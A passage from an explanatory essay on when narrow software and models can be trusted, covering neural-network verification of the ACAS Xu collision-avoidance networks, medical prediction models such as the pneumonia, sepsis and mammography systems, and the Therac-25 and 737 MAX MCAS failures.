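Three short calculations prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs. A rule that $y$ must stay above −0.5 fails, because the third row gives −1 at $x = 3$. Testing only −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 would have missed this counterexample.

With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that avoids trying most of them. It treats the value entering a unit and the value leaving it as separate unknowns, and first looks for numbers that satisfy all the linear conditions, even if some units break the on/off rule. It then repairs those units one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

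Reluplex also tracks the range each value can take. In the example, if $x$ lies between 1.5 and 3, the sum entering $b$ lies between 0.5 and 2, so $b$ must be on and Reluplex doesn't need to split on it. In the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules and checked each on the networks it applied to.

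| Situation | Rule | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 41 proved, 4 out of time | 110 |
| Same | "Clear" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Never "clear" | 42 proved | 8 |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear" | 42 proved | 3 |
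| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved | 5 |
| Intruder far enough away | "Clear" | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | Refuted | 11 |
| Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved | 28 |
| Intruder far away, previous advice "strong left" | "Clear" | Proved | 6 |

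Reluplex proved 130 of 171 checks, refuted 36, and timed out on five. The completed checks took about ten days of computing.

The 35 refutations in the second row were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may score "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away. Engineers judged this acceptable, so the fault was in the rule. The other refutation revealed a real error. Reluplex found an input on which the network's output did not match the table, confirming a problem already seen in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network.

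Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 cases in the current version of this test, including the five that Reluplex could not settle, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The rules hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

Speed matters for repairs too, since engineers can rerun every proof on retrained networks in under six hours.

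### Why five inputs help

Picture the possible inputs to a network as a space with one dimension per input. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a flat cut through that space. With a single input, 50 cuts make at most 51 pieces. With five inputs, they make at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{50}{k} = 2{,}369{,}936 .$$

Each layer of the aircraft networks has 50 units and can cut every existing piece again in the same way, so six layers allow at most about $2 \times 10^{38}$ pieces. That is still too many to list, but it is $10^{52}$ times fewer than the on/off combinations. With 50 or more inputs this reduction disappears, because 50 cuts can then produce every combination. The verifier, Reluplex, uses shortcuts that reduce the work further, and it needed about 37,000 splits per network on average for the rule in the first row of the table.

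Having few inputs also makes the rules easier to write. Engineers understand distance, angle and speed, so they can define "straight ahead and approaching" with a handful of inequalities. Nobody knows how to define "a pedestrian is crossing" as inequalities on the brightness of pixels.

Narrow scope therefore provides some of the safety that the common answer attributes to understanding. It helps lower the failure rate by letting engineers find and remove errors without explaining the network. It does little to reduce the severity of a failure, because the network has only five possible outputs but the wrong one could still contribute to a mid-air collision. How easily that could happen depends on whether a remote pilot has to approve the turn.

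### What the proofs leave open

A proof covers only the specified rule and range of inputs. The rule about an approaching intruder straight ahead applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within a few degrees of dead ahead, and both aircraft are flying fast. These conditions make up about one part in 40 million of the networks' input range by volume. They are particularly dangerous, so the proof matters more than the fraction suggests, but it does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. The rule against strong turns at large vertical separation, by contrast, covers every distance, angle and speed in the input range.

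A proof may also assume slightly different arithmetic from what the aircraft's computer does, because verifiers usually treat numbers as exact while computers round them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested how much this matters for small image classifiers. They dimmed each image until a verifier could only just certify it as safe from small changes, then searched the supposedly safe changes for one that made the network misclassify the image when actually run. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases (64 images, each tested with five ways of doing the arithmetic).

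Jia and Rinard searched for inputs at the very edge of what the verifier would accept, and such inputs are probably rare in ordinary use. But they warn that the gap could be much larger in some networks. They did not test ACAS Xu, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex doesn't guarantee correct results when numbers are rounded. One remedy is to make the verifier allow for the worst possible rounding, though its proof then depends on how the deployed system does its arithmetic. Another is to build networks from coarser numbers, so that rounding errors cannot accumulate.

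The most serious gap is that none of the ten rules covers whether the aircraft will collide. Each rule concerns one piece of advice at one moment. As the aircraft turns, the situation changes and the networks give new advice that depends partly on the old, so a series of individually reasonable turns could still end in a collision.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) checks the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and concludes that they are unsafe. In one encounter, the intruder approaches from almost directly behind. The networks keep advising a weak right turn and then switch to a strong one, while the distance shrinks from about 4,200 feet to under 1,800 in eleven seconds. Katz and colleagues had named this kind of check as a next step. It requires a model of how both aircraft move, so any proof about the combined system depends on the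 accuracy of that model.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Eight teams entered the 2025 verification competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven entered in 2026. The 2026 winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Its results on some of the tests show what the difficulty depends on:

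| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled all of the VGGNet16 cases. Part of the reason is that transformers use more complicated arithmetic than networks built from on/off units. The transformer and CIFAR-100 tests also left out many easy cases, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

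The rules for the image networks are also much weaker than those for ACAS Xu. They require only that small changes to the pixels of one given picture do not change its label. The 18 proofs about VGGNet16 do not cover new photographs. A verifier can therefore handle a large network if the rule covers a small enough range of inputs, but so far only networks with few input variables allow proofs that cover everything the system might encounter. Large language models are even harder to verify, because Qwen3-32B has over 200 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and nobody can write down its correct behaviour as a few inequalities.

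Verifiers are programs, and they make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT did so 94 times. The organisers can check a claimed violation by running the network on the counterexample. A claim that a rule holds is harder to check, and they usually accept it unless another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported that the rules held in all 200 vision transformer cases and received full marks. It may be right, but the winner could confirm only 123, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tests.

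The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Users would have more reason to trust any verifier, whether a person or an AI wrote it, if it produced a proof that a simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Where regulators stand

Collins Aerospace, which supplied the networks for aircraft parts, expects learned components in safety-critical functions to need rigorous verification to win approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still working out what to require. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports on the agency's first AI proposal. EASA planned a second for 2026, to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

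According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the first proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). It includes supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. The ACAS Xu networks learned from a table of known scores, so their training method would qualify.

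Their use might not, because an unmanned aircraft that followed a network's advice to turn without anyone's approval would seem closer to Level 3, or "advanced automation", in which the human user may not be present. EASA discusses Level 3 in draft technical guidance. Both the rules and this guidance were still proposals when EASA (2026) presented its approach to other aviation authorities in September 2026.

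Bailey quotes EASA as wanting AI systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". Verification can provide evidence of reliability, but it cannot explain why the network has just advised a remote pilot to make a strong left turn.

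## Medical prediction models: trusting results or trusting mechanisms

Engineers could prove properties of the aircraft networks because they could write down the right advice for many situations, but nobody can write down in advance which patients will die of pneumonia or which shadows on an X-ray are cancer. Doctors who use a model to predict such things can read the model, if its form allows that, or check how well it has worked.

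### Why a model treated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a US project tried several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The AUC here is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

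*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project still kept the networks away from patients. Another model consisted of rules that people could read, and according to one of them, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This pattern appeared in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they survived more often than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that was saving them.

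The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't see what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients. It computes a risk score as a sum:

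$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) .$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one of 46 facts about the patient, such as age or temperature, raises or lowers the risk. Each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of these facts. Doctors can look at every curve and redraw any dangerous one or set it to zero.

The asthma pattern turned up again, along with two that the original project had missed. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too got earlier and more intensive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the old network had probably also learned the chest pain pattern without anyone knowing, so the researchers who held it back had good reason to worry.

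Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put them roughly level with the readable model.

A curve can be easy to see and still hard to interpret. The curve for age shows the risk of death jumping at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only guess why. They warn that the curves show correlations, not causes. They also built a model with over 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and explained it by showing the six largest terms for each of three patients. People can inspect a model of that size, but it could easily contain an error like the asthma one in a curve that nobody has looked at.

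### How a dangerous model passes its tests

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma problem. Researchers usually test a model on patients they kept out of its training, but here those patients had received the same care as the rest. The model estimated

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient, usual care}),$$

whereas a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient, sent home}).$$

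For people with asthma, the two probabilities differ greatly. Correcting the model's asthma curve would probably lower its test score slightly, because the test patients with asthma did survive more often. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the uncorrected model is right for an insurer, who only needs to know what happens under usual care. The model is safe for that use but dangerous in an emergency room, although its scope is equally narrow in both.

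A network can also pass a test by learning a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in its training data but not everywhere else. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech et al., 2018) examines networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia was much more common in the X-rays from one hospital system than in those from another. On a test set that combined the two, a model that used only each system's pneumonia rate, without the images, had an AUC of 0.861.

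A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of two hospitals supplies 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 show pneumonia at the first hospital and 10 at the second. A model gives every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low one. The first hospital supplies 300 of the 310 X-rays with pneumonia and 700 of the 1,690 without it, so, with ties counted as half,

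$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{300}{310} - \frac{700}{1690}\right) \approx 0.78 .$$

The model would look fairly good while knowing nothing about lungs. At a third hospital it would be useless.

Zech and colleagues varied the gap between the hospitals' pneumonia rates in the training data to test whether networks exploited it. Networks trained with a larger gap exploited it more and did worse on X-rays from elsewhere. Training and using a network at a single hospital may not prevent similar problems. If intensive care has its own scanner, the network can learn to recognise that scanner's images and treat them as a sign of illness.

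*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a partial repair, in which a network was trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front, which can be a clue to how ill the patient is. The network then did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. As with the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the repair required knowing which cue to remove but not explaining the network.

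### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, whose software most US hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis.

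This model was a form of logistic regression, which people can normally read, but it was proprietary, and outside researchers had little information about it. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy to how Epic defined the task. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed, and it used antibiotics as an input. A doctor able to read the list of inputs might well have objected that if a patient is on antibiotics, somebody already suspects an infection.

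Later tests of the same model at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common, which are the hospitals that need it most.

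In 2022 Epic released a second version, which adds up the results of many small decision trees and is harder to read. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better in every system, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But Epic had also corrected problems with the first version's method, and each health system had tuned the new one to its own patients, so the comparison does not show that being able to read a model matters less than people think.

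Even the new figures are hard to interpret. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so cases everyone missed don't appear as failures.

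Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system, without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions of sepsis. Under one definition, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a lactate test, a blood test they often use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis still seems to come from what doctors have already done.

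Neither study shows whether patients did better because of the alerts. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### A trial of 106,000 women

The best evidence for trusting a model that nobody can explain comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

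The first three rows of the table come from Gommers and colleagues. The others come from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
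| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women called back for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were the trial's main measure, because they include the ones that screening missed. The rates amount to roughly 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces these cancers. The researchers had set out to show that AI would increase them by less than 20%, if at all. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the trial met that standard. An 18% increase would mean about 0.3 more such cancers per 1,000 women.

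Screening caught a larger share of cancers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.031$), and radiologists had less reading to do. It is too early to say whether fewer women will die. Deaths take so long to measure that researchers use cancers diagnosed between screenings as a substitute, explains Kristina Lång, the trial's lead researcher, in *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* (Bloomberg, republished by The Straits Times).

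Randomisation makes this evidence much stronger than an accuracy test. The trial assigned women to groups at random, so on average the groups were alike in age, genes and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Any difference too large to be chance must come from how radiologists read the mammograms. The trial also measured the effect of using the AI system, which the pneumonia records could not show. Measuring that effect did not require knowing whether the network was detecting tumours or something else that goes with them.

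The result applies to AI used together with radiologists, at least one of whom read every mammogram. Gommers said the study does not support replacing health professionals. The result is also an average over a limited number of women. By the $3/n$ rule, a type of harm that never occurred among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group could still affect as many as one woman in 18,000.

The harm from a wrong score depends on the care that the score replaces. A sepsis alert is added to ordinary care, so a missed case leaves the patient no worse off than without the alert, provided that nurses don't assume a patient is fine because no alert has fired. In the Swedish trial, a woman with a low score had her scan read by one radiologist instead of two. Some patients would not have been admitted to hospital if the pneumonia models had been used. All of these models output little more than a risk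 score, so we can infer almost nothing from their scope about how severe their failures are.

### New scanners and software updates

The Swedish trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists. Studies elsewhere suggest that these details matter.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a different commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. In a simulation of the system working without radiologists, with the same cut-off score for every machine, it flagged 90.5% of cancers on Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on Philips machines. The Philips group had 35 cancers, so the true figure could be from about 48% to 81%. Giving each machine its own cut-off raised the Philips figure to 77.1%, but the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same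 mammograms they tested the system on. Most of the system's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Google's system at 12 London screening sites, where it ran in the background without affecting care. The team had set the system's cut-offs using mammograms from several years earlier. At one of the two screening services, the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, it flagged 12.3%, compared with 5.3%. The system still ranked mammograms about as well as before, but its scores had shifted. The team noticed within about two weeks and changed the cut-offs.

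A shift in the other direction, toward missed cancers, would be much harder to notice. Extra recalls show up immediately, but a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening, which in the UK is three years later. Radiologists found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the London study. If the system had caught 70% of them instead of 80%, it would have missed about seven more.

Machines also change in less obvious ways. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines in the UK and found differences in radiation dose, image processing and software versions, some of which visibly affect the images. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI systems.

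The AI software changes too. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of a product called Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results came out. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The old version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the new version to 93.5%.

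That is a clear improvement, but some cancers lost the top score, including 11 of those that radiologists had found. Among the 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the total fell by only one even though the two versions gave different results for nearly a quarter of these women. A hospital that updates its software is probably getting a better product, but one that differs somewhat from the version the trial tested.

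### Whether proven results are enough

The philosopher Alex London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine is right to rely on proven results even when the mechanism is unknown, because it has always done so. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood.

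Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death. In a randomised trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo. London argues that if medical theories are this unreliable, doctors who choose a less accurate model because they can explain it may lose patients for the sake of an explanation that turns out to be wrong.

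London adds the condition that regulators should limit these systems to specific tasks for which tests have shown them to be accurate and reliable. On this view, people can trust a system's results only if its scope is narrow. Researchers can run a trial of sorting mammograms, but not of everything people might ask a general chatbot.

The Swedish system meets London's condition, at least for screening in Sweden. Hospitals installed Epic's first model before independent researchers had properly tested it, so that model did not meet the condition. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence against the hospitals' practice than against London's principle.

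The pneumonia networks are a harder case for London. Readable rules exposed the asthma problem before anyone was hurt. A randomised trial could have exposed it only by sending people with asthma home and counting the deaths, and might have missed it even then. Suppose the network had prevented 60 deaths among other patients and caused 20 among those with asthma. The trial would correctly have shown 40 fewer deaths, and hospitals would have adopted the network without fixing the fault. To find it, someone would have had to think of analysing asthma patients separately.

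The comparison with drugs is also weak because aspirin is the same molecule everywhere, and doctors know roughly how much human bodies vary, which helps them judge whether a trial in one country applies in another. Nobody knows as much about how a new scanner will affect a mammography network. London's best reply would be that hospitals can test the network again. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions on stored mammograms without putting any woman at risk, and a hospital could do the same before each update. This would catch large changes in accuracy, but not changes in how radiologists respond to the scores.

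Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give a more general defence in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They accept Humphreys's point that people cannot follow everything a complex simulation does, but argue that a result is trustworthy if the process behind it usually gives correct results. They name four kinds of evidence: checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results hold under different assumptions, the track record of similar methods, and expert judgement. Their account concerns computer simulations but extends naturally to medical models.

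It is difficult to decide what counts as the process, which critics of this kind of theory call the generality problem. The software that Blum and colleagues tested was fairly reliable on two machines and unreliable on a third. Its record is mixed if the process is "this software", but good if the process is "this software on a Siemens machine, with a cut-off of 37", although that good record is little guide to how the software would perform at another hospital. Zech and colleagues' networks were likewise reliable at the hospitals that supplied their training data. To tell which details belong in the description, people need to know what affects the output, and that requires at least some understanding of the mechanism.

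In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure. She concludes that developers should not use an opaque model for a serious decision if a readable one performs as well. She also warns against building a second model to explain an opaque one, because the explanation cannot match the original everywhere and may be wrong in important cases.

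The pneumonia study supports Rudin's argument almost perfectly. Epic's first model shows that a readable model doesn't help if the people who rely on it aren't allowed to read it. Mammograms are a more serious challenge to the argument, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. Rudin and others have built image networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, and a radiologist can see these comparisons. But the radiologist can't see why the network rates two patches as similar, and none of these networks has supporting evidence like the Swedish trial.

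Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to, because London objects to readable models mainly when they are less accurate. When a readable model is equally accurate, as it was for pneumonia, London's argument is no reason to prefer the opaque one. But doctors who can read a model can also make it worse by editing it. They were right to distrust the asthma curve, because they knew that asthma was dangerous. Many doctors in the 1980s would have been just as sure that a patient whose irregular heartbeats had stopped was safer, and would have wrongly changed a model that predicted otherwise.

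## Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX: fatal failures of narrow, readable software

The pneumonia models learned their dangerous asthma pattern from hospital records. In ordinary software, by contrast, programmers write every rule, so engineers can read the rules and change any that look dangerous. Two narrow, hand-written programs still killed people. One ran the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, and the other, MCAS, could push down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner.

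### How the Therac-25 worked

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays, both produced from the same electron beam (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). For electron treatment, magnets spread the beam over an area wide enough to be safe. For X-ray treatment, the beam hit a target that gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-rays that this treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment.

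The equipment for each mode sat on a turntable. In the turntable's third position, a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would land, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The machine was safe only when the turntable's position matched the beam. An X-ray-strength beam with no target or filter in its path would burn the patient.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Both could work without a computer and had hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam if something is out of place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts of the older machines' code.

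AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$. By the $3/n$ rule, supporting that figure would take 300 billion trials without a failure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even without a failure, 2,700 hours would only support an upper limit of about one failure per 900 hours.

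### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven machines in the United States and Canada. A typical single treatment is around 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rads can be fatal if it reaches the whole body.

| Place and date | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of one arm and shoulder |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November, but would have needed a new hip because of the overdose |
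| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown | Skin grafts, minor lasting disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis, then death after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April |

Three patients died from their overdoses or complications, although the last already had terminal cancer. The doses are rough estimates because the same fault delivered very different amounts when clinics reproduced it on different machines.

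### Eight seconds at the keyboard

Leveson and Turner know most about the two overdoses in Tyler, where the same operator made the same harmless typing mistake both times:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, when the patient needed "e" for electrons. The software began setting the magnets for an X-ray beam, which took about eight seconds.
2. The operator noticed, moved the cursor up, changed the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
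3. The part of the program that moved the turntable read the corrected letter and chose the electron position.
4. The part that set up the beam looked for corrections only during the first of several short delays, so it missed this one and kept the X-ray settings.
5. The screen showed the corrected treatment and the message "beam ready".

Nothing in the software checked that the turntable and the beam settings agreed. The first patient received a huge dose in less than a second. The dose overwhelmed the sensors that measured radiation, so the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202, along with "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear the patient. Because the machine had only paused, the operator pressed a key to continue, as usual. The patient was getting up to find help when the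 second burst came.

The clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years without an accident. By the $3/n$ rule, that record supports an upper limit of about 6 accidents per 1,000 patients, but only if conditions stay the same. The operator had become faster with practice, so the failure rate could rise without any change to the program, as with KataGo.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, went through the keystrokes with the operator until the error message appeared again. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will.

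### A counter that returned to zero

The 1987 Yakima overdose had a different cause. While the machine was getting ready, a set-up routine ran several hundred times. Each time it added one to a variable, and any value other than zero meant that the program should check the turntable's position. But the variable occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so

$$255 + 1 \longrightarrow 0 .$$

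The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. Leveson and Turner explain that the operator pressed the "set" button during one of these passes, while the turntable was still in the mirror position. The beam came on at full energy with no target in place and no magnets spreading it.

### Reading the code without understanding the machine

AECL could read the code, but it refused to show it to the hospitals. After the accidents, it hired a consultant to inspect the most safety-critical functions. For two of them, spreading the beam and selecting its energy, the consultant found no faulty path through the code but could give little assurance that none existed, because the code was complicated, it used many variables, and time was short. For both functions, AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

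Understanding the whole machine was harder still. AECL had produced little documentation, and the programmer left in 1986. The quality assurance manager apparently did not know that some of the code came from the Therac-20. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It claimed that its new switch arrangement made the system at least 100,000 times safer. The hospital physicist at Yakima later cited this claim to explain why the staff had not suspected the machine when their first patient developed burns.

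Operators knew even less. The operator in Tyler had been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic said the machine there had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After so many harmless warnings, operators had little reason to treat the next one as an emergency.

### The same error in an older machine

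The Therac-20 is unusually good evidence of what made these failures so severe. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students started using it. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' odd ways of editing treatments triggered the same software error. Separate circuits on the Therac-20 monitored the beam and stopped it from turning on, so no patient was at risk.

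The Therac-20 and Therac-25 gave the same kinds of treatment and contained the same faulty code. The error may well have occurred more often on the Therac-20 in Chicago than on the Therac-25 in Tyler, but in Chicago it only blew fuses. In Tyler it killed two people, because the software controlled the beam with no independent safeguard to stop a wrong command.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust could then push the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The control column also offered less resistance than regulators required in one test manoeuvre.

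Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, this software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes two dangerous features of MCAS. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. It could also activate repeatedly, so pilots who had brought the nose back up might have to do it again.

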